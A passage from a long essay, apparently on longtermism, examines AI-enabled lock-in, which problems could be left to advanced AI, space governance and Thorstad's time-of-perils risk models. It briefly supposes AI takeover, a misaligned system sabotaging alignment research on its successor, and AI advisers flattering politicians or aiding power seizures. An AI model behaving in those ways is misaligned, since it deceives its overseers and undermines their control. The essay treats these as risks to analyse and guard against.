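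When a reader of her 2026 post raised the settlement of space, Hutchinson replied that faster probes might overtake the early ones. If the early probes travelled at 99 per cent of the speed of light, this could hardly happen on the way to nearby stars. Even a beam of light would have to leave within about five weeks of a probe to beat it to a star ten light years away. Her reply is stronger for distant galaxies. Leaving aside the expansion of space, a probe sent a billion light years would arrive ten million years after light would, so rivals would have a very long time to launch something faster. But a power that already controlled the solar system might not allow any rivals.

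A regime would not need all of these technologies at the start. A world government that could secure itself for ten years could use that time to secure itself for another twenty, and then for forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He thinks it may already be possible, and cites the founders of the United States as an example. If their country wins the race to superintelligence and builds AI-enforced institutions on its constitutional ideas, they will have shaped the far future from the eighteenth century. This is also a clear case of the mediation reading, because the founders' influence would reach the far future only through the AI transition, although nothing they did concerned AI.

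*AGI and Lock-in* mainly examines whether stable institutions are feasible. It is especially confident that a society could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, since it could stop changing. It is less sure that people can align AI systems and prevent all drift in their goals. It concludes that a society stable for a trillion years is more likely than not to be possible, unless that society meets aliens. It also grants that almost nobody might want to build an institution that its founders could not later change.

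MacAskill also claims that lock-in this century is fairly likely. He argues that people in power have always tried to entrench themselves and their beliefs. For example, Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a dissenting Christian sect, killed about 200,000 people between 1209 and 1229, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. This history supports the claim that rulers will try to entrench themselves, but most failed to do so for long, so the argument still depends on AI making success much easier.

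### Whether the effects would last

Hutchinson doubts that we can shape values over millions of years, which is a version of the washing-out hypothesis. Hutchinson also thinks AI would push both toward and against lock-in. If AI made rulers immortal, it would remove one way dictatorships have ended. But new technologies have often upset the balance of power and broken earlier regimes, and AI would bring new technologies faster than ever.

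MacAskill answers that these shocks will run out, because a civilisation will eventually have discovered nearly everything, and no new weapon or medium will overturn its rulers. *AGI and Lock-in* adds that a coalition could be safe well before then if it were so dominant that no invention could let a weak rival overtake it. Neither answer covers the years before either point, when several powers might still be competing and inventions would be arriving fastest. Hutchinson does not rely heavily on her own intuition here, because she formed it in a world that superintelligent AI would probably make unrecognisable.

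In his reply to her, MacAskill put the chance of an event by 2100 that prevents Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars at under 1 per cent. He put the chance of an event by 2100 that meaningfully affects the long-term value of Earth-originating civilisation at over 50 per cent. He added that the second estimate would be lower if it counted only events whose effects people could predict to be good or bad, but not by enough to change the comparison.

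The first estimate is so low partly because it excludes AI takeover, since an AI that took over would still settle space. It also excludes most ways of killing every human, because MacAskill thinks other life on Earth would probably develop advanced technology in the time that remains. The Forethought essay puts the chance of this at more than 50 per cent if most other mammals survive, and gives about an even chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe if nothing from Earth did. Together these figures suggest that human extinction would leave the region empty only about a quarter of the time. MacAskill therefore suggests that preventing extinction might be worth about 75 per cent less than it first appears, assuming the replacement civilisations would be as good as a human one.

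These estimates are guesses about events that nobody has observed. One reader asked whether the first estimate allowed for mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), against which natural immune systems have little defence. The reader also noted that people may invent much more destructive technologies over the next 75 years.

The two estimates are also not enough to set priorities, because they cover losses of different sizes. An event that stops life from ever leaving Earth would destroy nearly all the value that longtermists hope for, while a "meaningful" change could be small. If the probabilities are 1 and 50 per cent, the two kinds of event would matter equally if the typical meaningful change affected a fiftieth as much value. MacAskill's conclusion therefore also depends on his view that futures run by humans could differ enormously in value.

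Another reader of Hutchinson's post questioned whether extinction is a special case. The case for preventing extinction requires that the risk fall and stay low, and people who expect this usually say that a civilisation spread across many stars would be too scattered for one disaster to destroy. But the same distance could protect a social system or a set of values. The reader concludes that someone who relies on space settlement to make survival permanent should also take other kinds of lock-in seriously, but allows that it could still be reasonable to think extinction special.

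### Russell's forecast and the question of when

Lock-in may be possible without being close, and people can easily confuse the two. In 1951, for example, the philosopher Bertrand Russell, with nuclear weapons in mind, predicted that one of three things would happen before the end of the century unless something quite unforeseeable occurred: human life would end, civilisation would collapse into barbarism after a catastrophic fall in population, or a single government would rule the world and hold all the major weapons. None of these had happened by 2000. Several rival states had nuclear weapons, and the population had more than doubled.

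Russell thought that a dangerous situation had to resolve itself soon, and it did not. His failed prediction shows that an unstable world can stay unstable for decades. It does not show that the danger was imaginary, since nuclear war came close several times and the world may have been lucky. Several countries might likewise hold powerful AI systems for a long time without any of them defeating the others or making its own values permanent.

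The Forethought essay compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always stops with the ball in one slot. This is a reason to expect that society will settle eventually, but not by any particular date. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that if a civilisation has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, then given enough time it almost certainly will. This doesn't establish a date either. If the chance were one in a thousand each year, it would take a thousand years on average, and the chance of it happening within the next century would be less than 10 per cent. The case for expecting it this century therefore rests mostly on the argument that AI will compress technical progress, along with the claim that rulers will use the results to entrench themselves.

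The AI transition might also consist of many changes with no single decisive moment. AI might speed up mathematics years before it produces good robots, and automated armies might exist long before anyone could reach another star. *AGI and Lock-in* describes a society that first protects itself against a few obvious dangers and then becomes surer of its values over hundreds of years, so nobody could name the date those values became permanent.

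If the transition is like that, the premise that the future passes through it becomes less informative, because most of what happens in the coming decades would pass through it just by happening during it. To decide what to work on, a longtermist would need to know which decisions are likely to become permanent, when people will make them and whether a given project could change them. A treaty on the ownership of other star systems, for example, might do nothing to stop a dictator from automating his police.

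### Importance and influence

Even if the AI transition determines the long-run future, people alive today may have little control over how it goes. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, discussed this problem in a 2018 talk, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* He accepted that AI will probably be among the most transformative technologies ever developed, but did not think this was enough to make work on AI a good way to influence the future. He argued that people also have to find something that could go either way and will then last, with foreseeably good or bad results. Someone in England in 1780 who wanted industrialisation to go well for people today could probably have done very little about it, even though industry turned out to be important.

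Garfinkel doubted the case for lock-in for similar reasons. He could find few choices that had lasted for centuries and whose results people could have predicted, and he thought the major religions were the most prominent examples of lasting choices. He also thought people would struggle to know what to fix in place, because a rule that seems good now might be harmful in a very different world. He thought truly irreversible decisions about AI were unlikely soon, even if progress was rapid. Automated armies and exact copies of AI systems partly answer his historical objection, since no earlier ruler had them. But they make it riskier to choose what to fix in place, because a mistake does more damage if later generations can't correct it.

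He nevertheless favoured work on AI safety and governance, because he knew of no cause that was highly assured of affecting the far future, and AI at least had plausible ways of doing so. He also estimated that fewer than a hundred people were working on it with the very long term in mind, though this reason has weakened as the field has grown. He warned that if a community's interest in AI stayed constant while its reasons kept changing, it might be engaging in motivated reasoning. In 2018 the best-known published argument concerned a single system that suddenly becomes far more capable than everyone else. By 2026 many longtermists had turned to the concentration of human power. Hutchinson thinks some developments could justify the change, including better results in alignment and the state of the US government. She thinks social reasons, such as the broader appeal of opposing concentrated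 power, would not, and she is unsure how far to follow the shift.

Contributing to a permanent outcome also does not always have a permanent effect. One reader of her post gives the example of the European Union's ban on battery cages for hens. Even if the ban lasts forever, the reader argues, spending $10,000 less on the campaign would not have changed the expected number of caged hens a million years from now, because that money mainly helps to bring the ban about a few years sooner. The same could be true of an alignment researcher who solves a problem that colleagues would have solved a year later. Solving it a year sooner matters for the far future only if it affects which outcome becomes permanent, as it might if developers were about to release a dangerous system.

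In his 2020 paper *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, MacAskill himself argued against assuming that people today have unusual influence. The title comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who believed the next few centuries would be the most decisive in human history. MacAskill asked whether this is true in a sense that matters for deciding whether to use resources now or invest them for later. He argued that the claim is extremely unlikely before one looks at the evidence, because a long future would contain so many other people. If there will be 10²⁴ future beings, the main estimate he and Greaves use, the eight billion people alive today are fewer than one in a hundred trillion. He judged the evidence for the claim too weak to overcome this. He also thought people's ability to influence events had grown over time and would probably keep growing, so later generations might be better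 placed to act.

One answer is that people alive today are not a random sample of everyone who will ever live. If a civilisation spreads from one planet to billions of galaxies, the people who live just before it spreads may be able to affect all of it, and nobody later can. The hinge of history question therefore depends heavily on the arguments about speed and lock-in. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future, meaning how widely its possible values are spread, will fall by about a third this century. At most two other centuries could reduce it by the same amount, which would make this one exceptional. Even so, any particular person might not be able to do much, since eight billion people and several governments share the influence.

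Doubts about predicting the far future apply to AI safety as well. Some people argue that longtermists should concentrate on preventing AI takeover because nobody can foresee the long-run effects of promoting good values or better institutions. MacAskill points out in the same essay that this is inconsistent. He expects civilisation to continue after a takeover, so preventing one is good for the far future only if a civilisation run by AI would be worse than one run by humans. That is a prediction about how good different futures would be. He sees no strong reason to trust it while refusing to judge whether a world dominated by the United States would have a better future than one dominated by China.

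A sceptic could reply that any two futures run by humans would resemble each other more than either would resemble a future run by AI, so it is easier to compare a human future with an AI one than to compare two human futures. That is plausible, and it might justify more confidence about preventing takeover than about which country should lead. But a sceptic who makes this reply can no longer claim that such judgements are hopeless, so work on values and institutions also deserves consideration. A sceptic who keeps that claim is left with preventing extinction as the main way to help the far future. On MacAskill's view of takeover, that would favour work on engineered pandemics over most work on AI.

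## Which problems could be left to advanced AI

The earlier formula for undercutting included s, the chance that AI solves a problem without help from work done now. If s is close to 1 for nearly every problem outside AI, today's work on those problems loses most of its long-run value. The sensible policy would then be deferral, or leaving a problem for later, more capable AI to solve.

### The case for leaving everything to AI

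MacAskill and Moorhouse present this argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* in order to argue against it. According to the argument, if developers build a misaligned superintelligence, it will take over, and earlier progress on other problems will no longer matter. If they build an aligned one, people can use it to solve those problems faster and better than they could have themselves. Either way, earlier work on anything except alignment adds almost nothing.

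One version of the argument also covers problems that people already know how to solve but haven't solved. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* discusses problems that would remain even if AI were aligned, such as malevolent rulers, permanent mass unemployment and the mistreatment of AI systems. One reader replied that human-level AI will probably lead to superintelligence, and superintelligence to a world that AI controls. If researchers can give an autonomous superintelligence adequate values, the reader argued, it will probably solve whatever else remains. An AI with that much power could end factory farming without winning votes, waiting for funding or waiting until consumers were ready.

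This version depends on a demanding sense of "alignment". Another participant in the discussion pointed out that people use the word for two aims, making an AI that works out what is right and does it, and making an AI that does what people want. The participant thought that almost nobody was working on the first aim. Someone else suggested Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs his own AI company, as an exception. He has said that an AI that cares about all sentient life may be easier to build than one that cares only about humans, because the AI will itself be sentient. But expecting an AI to turn out that way is different from knowing how to build one, and his company had published no alignment research when the discussion took place.

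An AI that does what people want will solve the problems its users want solved. The essay notes that nearly all moral philosophers think factory farming is wrong, yet the practice continues. An AI that serves the current preferences of farmers and shoppers might make factory farming cheaper and more widespread.

The essay expresses doubt that developers could build an AI that does moral philosophy well and then acts on its conclusions. One reason is that nobody knows how to grade philosophical answers, so developers cannot easily train a system to improve at them. The essay also predicts that AI will become good at AI research before it becomes good at philosophy, so the most dangerous period would arrive before the philosophical help. A reader objected that a superintelligence would, almost by definition, be better at philosophy than people are now. That is probably right about what a superintelligence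 could eventually do, but it doesn't show that the help would come in time or that anyone would act on it.

### When deferral fails

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept leaving some problems to advanced AI. They expect nanotechnology and technology for reshaping human preferences to arrive late in the process, so they see limited value in preparing for either now, beyond having a few people develop expertise. They also describe several conditions under which deferral fails.

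Some problems arise before any AI that could handle them. People trying to seize a country or a company could use AI well short of superintelligence. They would then control any later superintelligence, which might otherwise be able to restore the balance of power. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this danger comes earlier than AI takeover, because AI systems can take power more easily with the help of willing humans who already have some.

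In other cases, the chance to prevent a problem comes long before the problem does. Governments are now setting norms for autonomous weapons, and those norms could affect how many drones they build years from now. Early choices like these set precedents that later governments may find hard to change.

Solutions can also take years to put in place. Politicians and chief executives usually hold their posts for years, so most of the people in charge when superintelligence arrives will have taken their posts before then. They will also rely on what they already know, since they may not be able to learn fast enough once events speed up. Treaties also take a long time to negotiate, but the argument is weaker for them. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves suggest that AI negotiators could exchange secrets, agree on a deal and then forget everything except its terms, which might shorten the talks considerably.

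Finally, people may agree to fair rules only while they don't know who will benefit from unfair ones, a situation philosophers call a veil of ignorance. Suppose that the United States and China are equally likely to win a race to superintelligence, that the winner could take everything, and that each government values a share of the world's resources at the square root of that share. Without a deal, the race is worth 0.5 to each of them. A deal that gives the winner 80 per cent and the loser 20 per cent is worth 0.5 × (0.89 + 0.45), or about 0.67, so both would sign. If the deal were proposed only after the race, the winner would refuse, because it could have 1 without the deal and 0.89 with it. This illustration assumes that the deal would bind a winner with overwhelming power. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe ways to enforce such promises, including AI systems built to carry out a treaty,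 but these also depend on advanced AI.

All of these conditions concern timing. Roughly, deferral works if

h + l < d

where h is the date when capable AI reaches the people who have to act, l is the time they need to put its solution in place, and d is the date after which the solution comes too late. An early seizure of power brings d forward, as does a lasting precedent or the end of a race. Slow institutions lengthen l.

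Work done now may also fail on problems that can't be left to advanced AI. The essay on post-alignment problems says that people have made very little progress on some comparable philosophical problems in 300 years and probably won't solve these within ten. It presents pausing AI development as better than either leaving the problems to AI or working on them now. A funder therefore has to compare the chance that AI comes too late to help with the chance that present work fails.

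### Improving the help that AI will give

Someone who wants to leave a problem to AI can still do useful work on it now by influencing when AI can help, how good its advice is and who receives it.

Researchers can make AI helpful sooner by collecting data in a particular field, writing well-defined questions for AI to answer, and building software that lets a general model do specialised work. When progress is very fast, getting help even a few months sooner could matter. Governments can also get help sooner without better models. In 2025, purchasing and confidentiality rules made it hard for American and British civil servants in sensitive jobs to use the best publicly available AI systems. Officials who do get access may still distrust the advice, or follow it only when it agrees with them, and building trust takes time. Efforts to get helpful AI sooner could also speed up dangerous AI.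 Moorhouse has said he would not try to accelerate frontier AI in general, only AI help with the problems he and MacAskill describe.

The quality of advice depends on choices that developers make long before superintelligence. An AI adviser might flatter a politician and help with any scheme that keeps the politician in office, or it might raise objections and refuse to assist a seizure of power. Developers set out how their systems should behave in documents called model specifications, which have to cover unusual cases. For example, if a system must obey both the US Constitution and the president, developers have to decide how sure it must be that an order is unconstitutional before it refuses. Norms that developers settle now could carry over to much more capable systems.

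Access to advanced AI matters because a small group with the only superintelligent adviser would be hard to hold to account. Wider access would spread the benefits, but developers would have to withhold some knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons.

All of this work concerns AI, but little of it is alignment research. Someone who takes deferral seriously therefore has reason to support a fairly wide range of projects before the transition.

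### A test for which problems AI can solve

AI might arrive early enough to work on a problem and still be unable to solve it. The critics of undercutting suggest several questions to ask about each one.

One factor is how many kinds of progress a solution needs. They distinguish four: innovation, economics, culture, and politics and law. The more of these a solution needs, and the more independent they are of each other, the less likely AI is to solve the problem alone. If AI had an independent 80 per cent chance of succeeding at each of the four, it would have only a 41 per cent chance of succeeding at all of them. HIV is their example of a problem where innovation was not enough. Scientists developed extremely effective treatments, but political changes in the United States have since removed much of the money and organisation that delivered them.

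They also ask whether AI is good at each kind of progress the solution needs. They are most confident about innovation, expect AI to help with economics, and are much less sure about culture and politics. They acknowledge that such forecasts have a poor record, since AI systems have quickly done several things that people said AI could not do.

A problem is also harder to leave to advanced AI if people will use AI to oppose solving it. Nobody lobbies to preserve malaria, but meat companies will use AI to make factory farming more profitable and to defend it politically, so animal advocates cannot assume that AI will help them more than it helps their opponents.

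Whether to leave a problem to advanced AI also depends on how soon the work would help. A project that helps people within a year or two does so before AI can make it redundant. A project whose benefits are decades away is more likely to be made redundant, unless it also improves the transition to advanced AI, as animal advocacy would if it made AI systems more considerate of animals.

The critics' chart rates some sample causes on these dimensions, but they present it as an illustration and do not claim that the ratings are right. A funder using the test still has to estimate the answers to its questions.

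A discussion of cultured meat, which is grown from animal cells, shows how much those estimates can differ. The critics thought that even with an AI-designed process, companies would need years to build enough factories to compete with farms. A reader replied that rich investors could pay for many factories at once, so construction might take only a couple of years. The critics agreed that construction was not the main obstacle and were more worried about laws and consumers' attitudes. But they wondered whether very cheap cultured meat would change those attitudes quickly. If it would, the dimensions are not independent, and a big enough success in innovation and economics could lead to success in the others.

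### Two cases: an antiviral drug and rules for space

The table applies the test to two very different problems. The answers are judgements and do not come from the critics' chart.

| Question | Finding a new antiviral drug | Rules for claiming resources in space |
|---|---|---|
| What has to go well? | Innovation first, then approval and funding | Mainly politics and law |
| Is AI likely to be good at it? | Yes for finding compounds, less clear for the rest | Yes for drafting rules, unclear for getting rivals to agree |
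| Will opponents use AI too? | Rarely, though someone could design a resistant virus | Yes, any government or company that wants the resources |
| When does the work pay off? | Within years, if trials succeed | Perhaps decades later |

MacAskill and Moorhouse give drug discovery as an example of work that people can reasonably leave to AI. Suppose a laboratory would find a good antiviral compound in 2034 by ordinary methods. If AI could find an equally good one in 2032, the laboratory's search would add nothing. If AI needed until 2035, the search would find the drug a year earlier. The search therefore matters only for the period before AI can do the same job.

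The argument covers the search for a compound, but patients also need trials, approval and manufacturing. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech covid vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. The delay may have been partly because the agency has to give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. Better drug design would not have shortened that notice period. A funder who expects AI to transform drug discovery could therefore leave the search to AI and spend money now on faster trials and better emergency rules, so that patients benefit sooner from whatever AI finds.

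Rules for space are much harder to leave until later. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the Moon and other celestial bodies are "not subject to national appropriation". More than 110 countries have ratified it, according to International Business Times' *Who Owns the Moon?*, but it does not clearly settle whether a company may own the ice or metal it extracts. In 2015 the US Congress passed a law allowing American companies to own what they extract. In 2020 the United States and seven other countries launched the Artemis Accords, non-binding principles under which extraction does not count as appropriation. Critics say the accords favour American mining interests and bypass the United Nations. NASA (2026) announced in October that Uzbekistan had become the 77th country to sign.

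Meanwhile a United Nations working group is drafting its own non-binding principles under a five-year plan. In April 2026 its chair, Steven Freeland, said the group would hold up to six more meetings, starting on 24 September, and try to reach consensus by 2027, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*. The group published a consolidated draft in September. Ünüvar (2026) writes in *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* that these principles "may well emerge as the foundations of international space resources law". Ünüvar, a law lecturer, also advises the Moon Village Association, which attends the committee as an observer.

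Several of the conditions under which deferral fails seem to hold for space governance. The United States plans to build a permanent base near the Moon's south pole by 2032 for about $20 billion, and China is planning one too, so disputes could start within a few years. Governments have taken years just to draft non-binding principles. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty has stayed almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, which suggests that an early agreement can last a long time.

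But an early agreement does not always matter. Supporters of the Moon Agreement of 1979 wanted all of humanity to share in the Moon's resources. Only a handful of governments joined, none of them a leading space power, perhaps because those powers already knew that only they could get there. Even the 1967 treaty was unclear enough for the United States to adopt its own interpretation. The new principles could likewise go unused or be too vague to restrain anyone.

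MacAskill and Moorhouse think far more than lunar ice is at stake. Only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output reaches the Earth, so a country that built industry in space first could come to dominate the others without attacking them. They hope clear law would make other countries more willing to stop such a country while they still could. This is plausible, but a government that could win control of the solar system might ignore non-binding principles. The case for working on space law now is therefore stronger for mining in the next few decades than for dividing up other star systems.

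For other star systems, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a simpler rule. Countries could agree that nobody will send settlement probes beyond the solar system, at least for now or without wide approval. This would give people time to consult superintelligent advisers before deciding how to divide those systems. That hard question can be left until later, but only if countries agree now to keep it open.

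### Waiting until the dust settles

A related argument for waiting applies even if AI will not solve the problem. On this view, AI will change economies, governments and values so much that nobody can tell which of today's projects will still make sense, so people should save money, keep their options open and choose projects after the transition.

The advice to wait is sometimes right. Suppose a funder can pay for one of two projects, and AI will make one worth 20 units of benefit and the other worthless, with equal odds for each. Paying for either now is worth 10 on average. Waiting to find out which is better is worth 20, if the funder can still carry out that project. Waiting is better because it brings information, even though the average value of each project is unchanged. The critics of undercutting therefore need more than their answer that if AI is as likely to help a project as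 to harm it, the possibilities cancel out and the current plan remains the best bet.

Their other replies are stronger. People in any field can always learn more by waiting, so uncertainty about AI is not by itself a reason to stop work. Some knowledge will probably stay useful whatever AI does, including what causes chickens to suffer and much of human psychology. A field that waits also loses expertise, since specialists leave when the work stops, and it may then have nobody who can guide it through the transition. In the example, if the funder lost half its ability to carry out projects by waiting, the better project would be worth only 10 and waiting would gain nothing. Expertise is harder to preserve than money, because a foundation can invest its funds for ten years, but virologists it stops paying will find other jobs.

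The funder would also give up whatever the projects could have achieved in the meantime. And it would be relying on keeping some influence after the transition, which it might lose if someone used AI to seize power.

### Would AI solve alignment too?

If a later AI could do any intellectual work better than people, it could also do alignment research better. Someone who stops working on other problems because they expect AI to solve them seems to have the same reason to stop working on AI safety. Some researchers do propose handing much of alignment research over to AI systems.

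Supporters of alignment work reply, with good reason, that people need a trustworthy AI before they can rely on it for anything, and that a misaligned system helping to design its successor might sabotage the work. People therefore need to make the first powerful systems safe before advanced AI is available to help.

But this reply is an argument about timing, so it applies to any problem with an early deadline. If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right that people could use AI to seize power before AI could take over by itself, preventing that is at least as hard to postpone as alignment. Some alignment work could also be deferred under this reply. Researchers might focus on making the next few generations of AI trustworthy, and leave aligning far more powerful systems to those generations. The advice to wait also applies to AI safety, because AI systems and the laws governing them will keep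 changing, and some of today's safety research will be out of date by the time anyone needs it.

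## Preventing other catastrophes: pandemics, nuclear war and climate change

Longtermists value work on pandemics, nuclear war and climate change mainly for the future it protects, and how much that future is worth may depend on AI. These causes might still seem the least likely to be subsumed by AI, because people can leave a problem to advanced AI only if civilisation lasts long enough to build it, and this work makes that more likely.

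### How much one safer century is worth

The philosopher Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, borrows a simple model from Ord. Suppose that every century humanity survives is worth v, and that every century carries the same risk r of extinction, after which there is no more value. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

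If the risk is 20 per cent a century, a little above Ord's total, the future is worth only 4v, but at 0.1 per cent it is worth 999v.

Now suppose that a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and does nothing about later centuries. It raises the chance of surviving this century by f × r. Surviving is worth v/r, which counts this century and everything expected after it. The gain is therefore

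(f × r) × (v/r) = f × v

For a given f, the value of the project does not depend on the size of the risk, r. If r is 20 per cent and f is 10 per cent, the project adds two percentage points to the chance of survival, but survival is worth only 5v because later centuries are just as dangerous, so the gain is 0.1v. If r were 2 per cent, the project would add only 0.2 points, but survival would be worth 50v, and the gain would still be 0.1v.

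A tenth of a century of human life is worth a great deal, but most projects would cut the risk by far less. Thorstad points out that cutting it by a trillionth would be worth a trillionth of a century of human life, and that lifting several people out of poverty might be worth more.

Assumptions that favour longtermists help less than one might expect. If the value of each century grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, the same 10 per cent cut is worth 0.5v. If value grows with the square of that number, the cut is worth 4.5v. *High risk, low reward*, a later version of Thorstad's paper, adds growth with the cube, which might happen if settlers spread through space in every direction. The cut is then worth 60.5v. With no growth, cutting the risk by 10 per cent in every century is worth about 0.56v.

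When Thorstad posted *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter objected that value might jump much faster than this. A civilisation that used a sizeable share of the Sun's energy could be worth more than a billion times as much per century as ours. This is a strong objection, because if every later century were worth a million times as much as this one, the 10 per cent cut would be worth about 80,000v, even if the risk stayed at 20 per cent. But few people expect such a large jump within a century without advanced AI.

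### Why lasting safety may depend on AI

Thorstad thinks longtermists who believe the risk is high should rely on what he calls the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan. It holds that existential risk is high now but will drop to a low level if humanity gets through the present period. Suppose that the danger lasts for this century only and that the risk then falls to q in every later century. Surviving this century is now worth v/q, so the gain is

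f × r × v/q

With the same 20 per cent risk and 10 per cent cut, and a later risk of 0.1 per cent, the gain is 0.1 × 0.2 × 1,000v, or 20v. That is 200 times the 0.1v from the constant-risk model, although the project does exactly the same thing. (The letters q and s in this section do not mean what they meant in the earlier formula for the share of its value that a project keeps.)

The table shows how the gain changes if the danger lasts longer. The first row comes from the formula above, and Thorstad calculated the others.

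| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% a century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2v | 20v | 200v |
| 2 centuries | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
| 5 centuries | 0.9v | 8.3v | 82v |
| 10 centuries | 0.4v | 2.8v | 26.9v |
| 20 centuries | 0.1v | 0.4v | 3.0v |
| 50 centuries | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

A longtermist therefore needs the risk to fall soon and by a large amount. Thorstad considers three reasons to expect this that do not involve AI and finds all of them weak.

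One reason to expect risk to fall is that humanity will become wiser. Ord, for example, hopes that it will grow more patient and united. Thorstad replies that uniting the large countries under one government would multiply the number of people that government had to protect by at most twenty, and so could make it care at most about twenty times as much about their survival. A fall in risk from 20 per cent to 0.1 per cent is a factor of 200.

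Economic growth might also reduce existential risk. In a model published in 2020, Leopold Aschenbrenner assumed that producing more consumer goods raises the risk and that producing more safety lowers it. As people get richer, extra goods add less to their lives, and they have more to lose. A society that spent its money well would therefore move workers and research into safety until the risk fell towards zero. Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments, but he objects that the largest risks come from new technology, not consumption. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a machine that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can push one towards it. Countries also tend to spend too little on safety when most of the benefit goes to other countries.

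The third reason is space settlement. It would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk at about 1 in 10,000 over the next century. Settlements on Mars would do little to protect people from a hostile superintelligence. A commenter thought they would do better against pandemics, since colonists would live behind airlocks and could see people dying on Earth before the disease reached them. Thorstad answered that people who fear extinction by pandemic imagine something like a virus that silently infects everyone before it becomes deadly, and such a virus might reach Mars too.

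Thorstad deliberately sets aside the remaining argument, which concerns AI. He notes that many people in effective altruism expect a superintelligence, if it does not kill everyone, to have the foresight to keep existential risk permanently low. *High risk, low reward* mentions a version in which AI puts civilisation under a single authority that can manage every such risk. He concludes that this argument matters more if the other arguments for a time of perils fail. Whether stopping a pandemic is worth 0.1v or 20v could then depend on what AI does afterwards.

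Some commenters thought he had dismissed the alternatives too quickly. One listed cheap detection of pathogens, local production that could restart after a disaster, and AI police that could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. The AI police would need advanced AI, but the other two would not.

Another argued that a constant risk is implausible because a civilisation that has survived for many centuries has probably never faced much danger. Suppose the risk is the same every century and is equally likely to be 20 per cent or 0.1 per cent. Anyone alive after ten centuries could be about 90 per cent sure that it was 0.1 per cent. But this does not make risk reduction more valuable, because a 10 per cent cut is worth 0.1v in either kind of world. To get 20v, a longtermist has to combine the large risk of the dangerous world with the long future of the safe one,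 a mistake that someone else in the same discussion warned against. The argument works only if some worlds are dangerous now and safe later.

Longtermists do not have to be sure that the risk will fall. If there is a 1 per cent chance that it falls to one in a million per century after this one, the 10 per cent cut is worth about 200v. Thorstad accepts that even a very small chance of a strong enough fall can make risk reduction astronomically valuable. But he replies that longtermists still need a reason to believe in a permanent fall, and that any doubt about it should reduce the advantage they claim for their work over helping people now.

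### Reaching the transition and getting through it

Suppose that aligned AI really is the main hope of lasting safety. Most of the long-run value of preventing a pandemic then depends on AI, which is the mediation reading. But that does not make the work worthless. Let s be the chance that civilisation reaches transformative AI intact, and let a be the chance that the AI transition then goes well and ends the time of perils. Then

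chance of a good future = s × a

If, for illustration, humanity has a 95 per cent chance of surviving other catastrophes and an 80 per cent chance that AI goes well if it survives, the chance of a good future is 76 per cent. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.8 points to that figure. If AI researchers raise the chance that AI goes well to 90 per cent, the same improvement in survival adds 0.9 points. Progress on alignment therefore makes preventing pandemics more valuable for the long run. Preventing pandemics also makes alignment research more valuable, because people are more likely to be around to use it.

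Despite this symmetry, the two kinds of work need not receive equal money. With s at 95 per cent, removing every danger before the transition would add only four percentage points to the chance of a good future, while making the transition perfectly safe would add 19. A longtermist who accepts these figures has reason to put most of the money into AI if the cost of each point is similar. If pandemic prevention could add a point much more cheaply, some of the money should go there first.

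How much anyone can raise s also depends on how soon transformative AI arrives. Suppose there is a 0.1 per cent chance each year of a catastrophe that would stop civilisation from reaching it, and a project halves this chance. If transformative AI arrives in five years, the project raises s from about 99.50 to 99.75 per cent, a gain of 0.25 percentage points. If it arrives in thirty years, the project raises s from about 97.0 to 98.5 per cent, a gain of 1.5 percentage points. The project is worth about six times as much in the second case.

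Early AI could also make those years more dangerous. If its arrival raised the annual risk to 0.6 per cent during the five years, halving that risk would again add about 1.5 points. So someone who expects AI soon has one reason to care less about other catastrophes and another to care more. Which reason is stronger depends on how much AI raises the other risks.

A disaster could also lower a without changing s much. If a war or a pandemic killed a hundred million people and left enough survivors and factories to build advanced AI, the survivors might build it in a more frightened and divided world. Governments that had just fought each other would find it harder to agree on safety rules. A project that prevented the disaster would then raise a as well as s.

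### If misaligned AI would kill everyone anyway

Some people think that if a superintelligence is built under anything like present conditions, everyone will most likely die. They therefore think that preventing a pandemic would give people only a few more years, and that the best way to help anyone, including animals and the poor, is to stop that AI from being built.

Critics of undercutting reply that a worldwide nuclear war would also make most present work pointless, yet few people conclude that everyone should drop their other work to prevent one. People consider how bad the war would be, how likely it is and how much they could reduce that likelihood. The critics think the same reasoning applies to AI, since other work keeps most of its value if the chance of catastrophe is moderate.

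They allow that AI may deserve more attention than nuclear war because it may be more likely to cause an existential catastrophe and to leave no survivors. AI is also still in development, so working on its risks now is like working on the risks of nuclear weapons in 1943. But if AI work does more good for these reasons, it outweighs work on nuclear war rather than subsuming it.

The reply has less force for someone who is very pessimistic about AI. If a is 10 per cent, raising s by one percentage point adds only 0.1 points to the chance of a good future, while raising a by one point adds almost a whole point. AI work would then be about nine times as valuable for each point gained, and pandemic prevention would have lost most of its long-run value. If a were zero and nobody could raise it, neither pandemic prevention nor AI safety research would have any long-run value. People would then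 have reason only to do good in the time left, and stopping a deadly disease next year would be an excellent way to do that.

The argument also treats every bad outcome as extinction. MacAskill thinks humans would probably survive an AI takeover. The transition to transformative AI could also end in a lasting dictatorship. In either case, people would still suffer from disease, hunger and war, and whether earlier work could help them would depend on who was in control.

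### Engineered pandemics

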